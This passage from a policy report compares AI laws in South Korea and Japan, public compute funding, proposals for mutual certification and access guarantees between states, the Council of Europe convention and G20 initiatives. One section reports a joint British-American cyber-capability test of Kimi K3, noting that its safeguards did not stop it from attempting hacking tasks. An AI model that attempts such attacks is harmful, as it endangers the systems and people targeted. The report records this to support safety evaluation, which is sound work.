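For at least the first year, the ministry is generally not investigating or fining companies, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties still apply during this period, whereas the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Korean companies can use the time to correct mistakes with the help desk's advice, and customers can already insist that suppliers follow the law. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reported that Amazon's cloud division praised this approach as a model for other countries. Amazon benefits from the approach, but the argument for teaching companies before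 punishing them is reasonable.

The words "at least" make the grace period less predictable. On 8 December, with the period due to end in January, the Electronic Times reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation had asked for an extension because the government had not settled the detailed criteria. If the government agrees, companies that prepared on time will lose out, as some did when the EU postponed its rules. Even a full penalty might not make a reluctant company comply. If labelling its output properly cost 50 million won, a company that cared only about money would rather pay a single fine.

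### Complaints from both sides

A Startup Alliance survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, published in December 2025, seven weeks before the act took effect, found that only 2% had a plan for complying with it. A grace period helps these companies only if they use it to prepare, and a year later small businesses were still telling the Electronic Times that they were not ready.

American companies mainly wanted the rules to define roles more clearly. In its comments on the draft decree, the industry association CCIA (2025) asked the government to separate a developer's duties from those of a company that builds AI into its own service, and to define "user" as the person who receives the final product. ITIF, a Washington think tank, liked the act's ambition but criticised its "blunt regulatory mandates" in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025).

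Korean civil-society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, think the law is too weak. They wanted it to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does, but it bans none. The day after it took effect, they accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The National Human Rights Commission had also objected in 2025 to postponing enforcement.

The industry and civil-society groups disagree about how strict the law should be, but both have reason to want it to correct how it defines each party's role. An employer that understood its duties towards job applicants could plan how to meet them, and applicants would know whom to hold responsible. The president's AI council has told the ministry to change the protected group from "users" to "affected persons" and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the companies that use AI.

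### Amendments in 2026

Parliament has already amended the act, mostly to support industry. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to give priority to AI products and services when buying. Officials are not liable for losses from these purchases unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. The amendment also provides for research institutes and helps people who cannot easily afford AI services. These changes do not affect what developers must do to keep their products safe.

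Other bills would change the duties. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine in the six weeks to 3 August. Two would make labelling easier to plan for. One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, and the other would make developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service companies responsible for visible ones. Another would treat AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact.

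The bill that matters most for frontier models would let the state designate and manage any model that seriously threatens national security or public safety. The government would have more control than under a compute threshold because it could act on a small but dangerous model. However, the law would be less predictable unless the bill set out criteria for designation and a way to appeal.

The ministry's study group seems to prefer smaller changes. The Electronic Times reported on 9 December that the group's draft would tidy up the act's terms, keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and deal with AI agents under existing law. Individual ministries are preparing AI rules too. In November the vice-chair of the president's AI council, Ha Jung-woo, promised common principles for these laws so that companies could predict them, according to the Electronic Times.

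### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's government signalled in early 2024 that it preferred strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, but the law it adopted in 2025 is very light. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles and no penalty chapter, sets no compute threshold, and does not define high-risk uses.

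Article 7 applies to any business that develops, provides or uses AI. These businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient, and they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the act. The act does not explain what cooperation involves, but it could mean answering a questionnaire about safety tests or following a new guideline on fake images. The duty probably extends to foreign companies. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that the act does not mention them, but that parliamentary discussions made clear it should apply to them.

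Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, considers how to respond, and gives companies guidance and advice. If a chatbot revealed private medical records, for instance, officials could investigate how this happened and advise the developer to change its safeguards. They could not use this act to search the developer's offices, fine it or order it to withdraw the chatbot. Privacy, copyright and other laws would still apply.

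A dispute over Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows how hard it is to judge whether advice works. In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office asked the social network X to make improvements after people used Grok to create sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month. But regulators in other countries, including Britain, were investigating and could impose large fines, so Japan may have benefited from the threat of those fines.

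The act also requires the cabinet to adopt a basic plan for AI, which it first did in December 2025. A headquarters of the prime minister and all the other ministers prepares the plan. According to the OECD, the plan has three principles and four basic policies, and the first principle is to promote innovation while reducing risks. The plan guides ministries and public spending. Companies don't have to meet its targets, but it can help them predict which guidelines and subsidies will come next.

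### Public money for models and computing power

Neither law could have kept Fable 5 running in June. South Korea and Japan are spending public money to try to reduce the risk from another cut-off. The two acts provide a legal basis for this spending, but a company's safety duties do not depend on whether it receives support.

South Korea's government proposed spending about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) on AI in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In August 2025 it chose five teams to compete to build a national model, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It eliminated two of them in January 2026. One was Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest search company. The government decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, although Naver could have kept using the component if Alibaba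 had stopped publishing new versions.

The government is also planning a National AI Computing Center, with 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. In October 2025 the American company Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies, so the country's computing power will still depend on American exports.

Japan's act explicitly aims to keep the ability to develop AI in the country, and directs the government to expand and share computing facilities and data. The economy ministry's budget for the 2026 financial year included 387 billion yen ($2.5 billion) for domestic models, data and AI for robots. The government also planned to support a new national model with about 1 trillion yen over five years. Since 2024 it has helped Japanese developers pay for computing power through a programme called GENIAC.

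Developers in both countries can train their own language models, but so far none of these models matches the leading American ones. A domestic model can still be a useful fallback for a hospital or a ministry, which may need reliable Korean or Japanese more than the highest test scores.

### Written duties or advice without penalties

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that provide AI or products based on it | Those that develop, provide or use AI in business |
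| Main duties | Specific ones for high-impact, generative and very large AI | Cooperation with government measures |
| Foreign companies | Some must appoint a representative | No representative required |
| Government powers | To investigate, and to order a correction or suspension | To study cases, and to give guidance and advice |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won | None |

A developer in Japan can be confident that this act will not delay a launch or lead to a fine, but it can't tell from the text what the government will ask it to do. A company that depends on public contracts may feel unable to refuse a request. Such requests resemble the informal ones the American government made to developers in the summer of 2026, though Japan has no export-control order to threaten developers with.

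A developer in South Korea can read most of its duties in advance, and the government can issue an order if advice fails. This design suits frontier models better than Japan's does, because one company's refusal to comply could do great damage. For ordinary business software, Japan's approach may be enough, because existing laws cover many of the harms and officials can update guidelines quickly.

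Each government could fix the main weaknesses in its approach without adopting the other's system. Japan could require developers of the largest models to answer questions about safety, with a penalty for refusing, and leave everyone else under the current guidance. South Korea could end its grace period one duty at a time. It could start with the duty to appoint a representative, because the criteria for that duty are already clear, and wait to fine companies over high-impact AI until six months after it has settled which companies must protect which people.

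## Agreements between states: certification, joint testing and guaranteed access

South Korea can fine a foreign developer, but only the government that controls the developer's model can promise to let it keep running. Agreements between states could secure that promise and spare developers a separate review in every country. Researchers have proposed that states certify each other's regulators, accept each other's tests and guarantee access to models, but governments have so far agreed to much less.

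### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, an approach known as jurisdictional certification. The organization would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Each country would license its own developers.

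Countries would license large data centres, companies that train models above a compute threshold, and the development of those models. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The paper gives 10^24 operations as an example threshold, a tenth of the EU's, but expects regulators to adjust it over time.

Trade restrictions would give the certificates force. Members would ban AI products from uncertified countries, along with other goods whose supply chains use such AI. They could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and colleagues took the idea from three existing systems:

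| Field | International body | What it examines | What a country risks if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | How well the country oversees air safety | Other countries can ban its airlines |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Whether the country follows the organisation's standards | Foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away |
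| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force | The country's laws and whether they work in practice | A place on a public grey or black list |

None of these bodies can itself close a market. The aviation organisation publishes its findings, and national authorities decide whether to let a country's airlines in. In shipping, even a ship from a compliant country may face inspections and delays if it has used a port in a non-compliant one.

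The share of countries complying with the money-laundering recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This shows that public lists and the threat of lost business can change laws, but it is hard to measure whether criminals launder less money as a result. Similarly, an AI organisation could count the countries with a licensing law long before it knew whether the licences prevented disasters.

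The proposal would leave states a good deal of control. National regulators would deal with developers directly, so their technical secrets would not have to go to an international organisation that rival governments might try to exploit. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, which would be cheaper than building its own agency.

Developers would gain predictability because a licence from one certified country would meet the basic condition for selling in all of them, although members could add requirements. But a careful developer could lose its foreign markets if its national regulator failed an audit. The organisation could reduce this risk by giving the country time to fix the problem and monitoring its developers directly in the meantime.

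### Why a state might stay out

A government deciding whether to join would compare the cost of the rules with the value of the markets it might lose. Suppose a country's AI developers make a profit of 25 on sales of 100, and complying would cost them 5. If the country joins, their profit falls to 20. If it stays out, they avoid that cost but can no longer sell to member countries. If profit falls in proportion to sales, losing a fifth of their sales would also reduce their profit to 20. Staying out is therefore worse for them than joining if member countries buy more than a fifth of what they sell.

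Given these numbers, most countries with an export industry would join. A country with no AI industry has almost no such exports to lose, and it might attract developers looking for weak rules. Restricting chip sales to that country would be a stronger threat, because its new data centres would need the chips.

The threat to ban goods made with uncertified AI is least convincing against the United States. Companies across the American economy use AI to write software and design products, so a full ban could cover a large part of what Europe buys from America. European governments would probably back down before imposing it. By contrast, a country that bans a foreign airline loses little, because its passengers can usually fly with another one.

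Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Governments would then enforce the rules by default and need a special effort to avoid doing so. They acknowledge that this could also make the system fragile, because if a few large markets left, the others would have less reason to stay and more could leave.

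Open-weight models are another gap, because a trade ban can stop a company from selling a model but can't easily stop people from downloading a free one. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

The paper also considers starting with a small group of like-minded countries. Such a group could agree faster and share sensitive information more freely, but countries outside it would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. Starting small is still more realistic, because the great powers have less of a common interest in AI than they do in safe aircraft or in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

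### The joint test of Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already work together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In July 2026 the two bodies tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

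One test measured how far Kimi K3 could get towards exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the best models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of hacking.

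Both governments therefore had the same evidence before anyone could download the model. They also published the limits of that evidence. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the American models ran without some of the safeguards their customers encounter. Kimi K3's overall rating was based on a single set of tasks, because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run.

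In addition to the joint test, Britain's AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again on its own after the release of the weights, using the method it had applied to other open-weight models.

### From shared results to mutual recognition

Each country would decide under its own law whether to restrict Kimi K3, as the assessment makes no recommendation. Two countries could reach opposite decisions from the same results. For example, a British rule restricting any model that could complete the simulated attack at all would cover Kimi K3, but an American rule restricting only models that succeeded at least half the time probably wouldn't.

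A common threshold would not settle every case either. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%. If the legal threshold were 25%, the institutes would need many more attempts before a regulator could defend its decision in court.

Kimi K3 was also a politically easy model to test jointly, because its developer was in neither country. Mutual recognition would require Britain to accept an American assessment of an American model, including any mistakes, as EASA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Close technical cooperation does not guarantee favourable treatment. The US administration refused Britain an exemption from its export-control order only weeks before the two institutes published their joint results.

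An agreement on mutual recognition would have to specify the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the tests, the number of attempts and how long the results stay valid. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, offers one precedent. According to Trager and colleagues, its testing bodies review each other's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another member has done. A ban on repeat tests would be premature for AI, because the tests are still new and developers keep updating their models.

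Governments could begin by accepting each other's test results while making their own decisions. If Britain, the EU and Japan each spent four weeks testing a model, one after another, the developer would wait 12 weeks. It would wait five if they relied on one four-week test and then made their separate decisions during the following week. Each government could still repeat a test if it found a specific reason to doubt the result.

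Classified tests would be harder to share. The NSA might tell Britain that a model had failed without explaining how. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could consider a government's recommendation even if the government withheld its technical reasons, but they expect such advice to be less persuasive. Britain could reasonably delay a launch briefly on such a warning while it ran its own tests, but a long ban would need evidence that the developer could respond to.

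### Fallbacks and guaranteed access

Common tests would not stop a government from cutting off foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, propose a layered strategy for countries without a frontier developer. They would negotiate guarantees of access while also building fallbacks at home:

| Fallback | What it provides | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run models | Open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
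| Adapted national models | Better service in local languages and specialised fields | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing and skilled staff | The ability to judge, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Control of data | Legal power over data and audits of the systems that use it | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |

By comparison, they put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips at $3 billion to $5 billion. Countries could share some of these costs with their neighbours. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn against neglecting ordinary computer security, because recent AI-assisted attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

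They also advise organisations to have a second supplier, preferably under a different government, and to keep their own copy of an open model's weights. To use that copy, an organisation also needs enough hardware to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power and has one of the leading government testing institutes, but it still lost access to Fable 5 in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that its remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. They want countries like Britain to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies.

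A guarantee could take the form of a treaty between governments or a contract with a developer. The terms might look like this:

| Term | Treaty | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days' consultation, or written reasons within 72 hours in an emergency | A warning as soon as the developer learns of a restriction |
| Narrow grounds | A published list of dangers, with limits only on the users or functions concerned | A list of reasons for which the developer may withdraw the model |
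| Continuity of service | Continued access for hospitals, power grids and cyber defenders during a dispute | A retained older version or help with moving to another supplier |
| Remedy | A quick ruling by a joint panel | Refunds and compensation |

Only a treaty can restrain the government. A contract promising 30 days' notice would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the order, but the contract could have settled who paid for the disruption. Developers would probably charge more for such a promise or cap the compensation, since a single order could trigger claims from thousands of customers at once.

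Notice helps a customer much more if it has a fallback ready. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to switch models and a cut-off lasts 18 days, as in June. The hospital loses all 18 days without notice and 16 days with 14 days' notice. If it has a tested fallback that takes two days to start, it loses two days without notice and none with 14 days' notice.

### Will a government bind itself on national security?

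A government that has promised to supply a model will be reluctant to keep doing so if it comes to consider the model dangerous. Trager and colleagues explain that World Trade Organization agreements already let a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. If a treaty on access used the same wording, the supplier could end access whenever it invoked security.

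Governments also tend to exclude security from their AI laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found such exemptions across its sample and notes that the separate rules for defence and security are often unpublished. Exemptions from domestic law are only indirect evidence about treaties. But if countries without frontier developers want discretion over security matters, the United States and China are unlikely to want less.

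The objection applies less to a promise about procedure than to a promise never to cut off access. American courts already enforce some procedural limits in national security cases, as they did for Ralls. A treaty could similarly require the supplier to give reasons and an expiry date for any cutoff, while leaving the final decision to the supplier.

The supplier would also gain from such a treaty. The United States degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service after that. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived its own, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI could lead to the same duplication, even among allies. A credible guarantee would help American developers keep their foreign customers.

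Dependent countries have some bargaining power too. The Dutch company ASML leads in the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. However, the country supplying AI can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A guarantee on those terms makes supply more secure but reduces the dependent country's freedom to choose its partners.

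A procedural agreement among allies is therefore plausible, but nobody should treat it as a substitute for a fallback.

### The Council of Europe's unfinished treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires countries that join to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. Countries outside Europe can also join.

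A country that signs a treaty accepts its main obligations only when it ratifies it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories as of late October 2026, including Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

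The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from countries that are. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. If the fifth came on 20 January 2027, for example, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

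Even then, a frontier developer would learn little about its duties from the convention. Each country chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or use other measures. Norway chose to apply them directly. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, so developers there already have to follow more detailed rules. The convention does not set up a licensing system, require countries to accept each other's model tests or guarantee access to foreign models. Article 3 also lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security.

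### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The world's largest economies have so far agreed only on voluntary statements about AI. On 2 September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, the G20 adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of industrial growth. The accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) encourage countries to share information and prepare workers for AI. Companies and research institutions support the objectives "voluntarily".

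China and Russia joined every other G20 member in backing the American-led framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Their support was easier to get because the framework requires so little. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that members preferred existing regulators to new AI watchdogs but still had major differences over oversight and safety.

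Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact on 30 November, with four aims set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
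- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that can't afford their own testing institute.

These aims could make the rules more consistent if the final text defined an incident, set a reporting deadline and specified what evaluators may examine. They would not keep a foreign model available in Britain. Burnham told the United Nations in September that common standards should secure the transparency and access needed to strengthen preparedness, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). The November proposal could add a duty to consult allies before cutting off a model.

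Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. That will be a difficult role. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, China's ambitions and divisions inside the British government among the obstacles. Deccan Herald reported that the United States has already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" of AI. Voluntary standards that each country applies itself would have a better chance than a new organisation with its own powers.

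| Agreement | Who has accepted it | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, of which the EU has ratified | Will bind the countries that ratify it, but has not taken effect |
| AI Prosperity Compact | All G20 members | Voluntary |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | A proposal |
| Dumfries House Principles | Developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Voluntary |

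The last of these comes from companies. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies agreed to ten principles for responsible development after King Charles III invited them to a meeting in Scotland. The principles may influence what companies do, but a state can't rely on them as it could on a treaty.

### International principles before a British law

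Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passes its own AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, although he accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for a comprehensive law. In its reply on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. It has set no timetable for a bill.

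Waiting has some advantages. Britain is a fairly small market, and developers might delay products there if its rules differed from everyone else's. A law based on an international agreement would also be less likely to need rewriting.

But if the government introduced a bill in January 2028 and Parliament took a year to pass it, the law could not take effect before 2029. Until then, AISI would depend on developers' cooperation, and developers would not know what Britain planned to require. The summit might also produce no agreement, or one too vague to turn into law. The delay may partly reflect disagreement at home. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

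Trager and colleagues assume instead that the leading countries will first build national regulators and then harmonise their rules. That order suits Britain better, because other governments could examine a working law and AISI's experience of enforcing it. Britain could start with a short act that gave AISI the right to test frontier models before release, set a deadline for each test and required developers to report serious incidents. An agreement based on Burnham's four aims would need most of these powers anyway, and Parliament could adjust the details after the summit.
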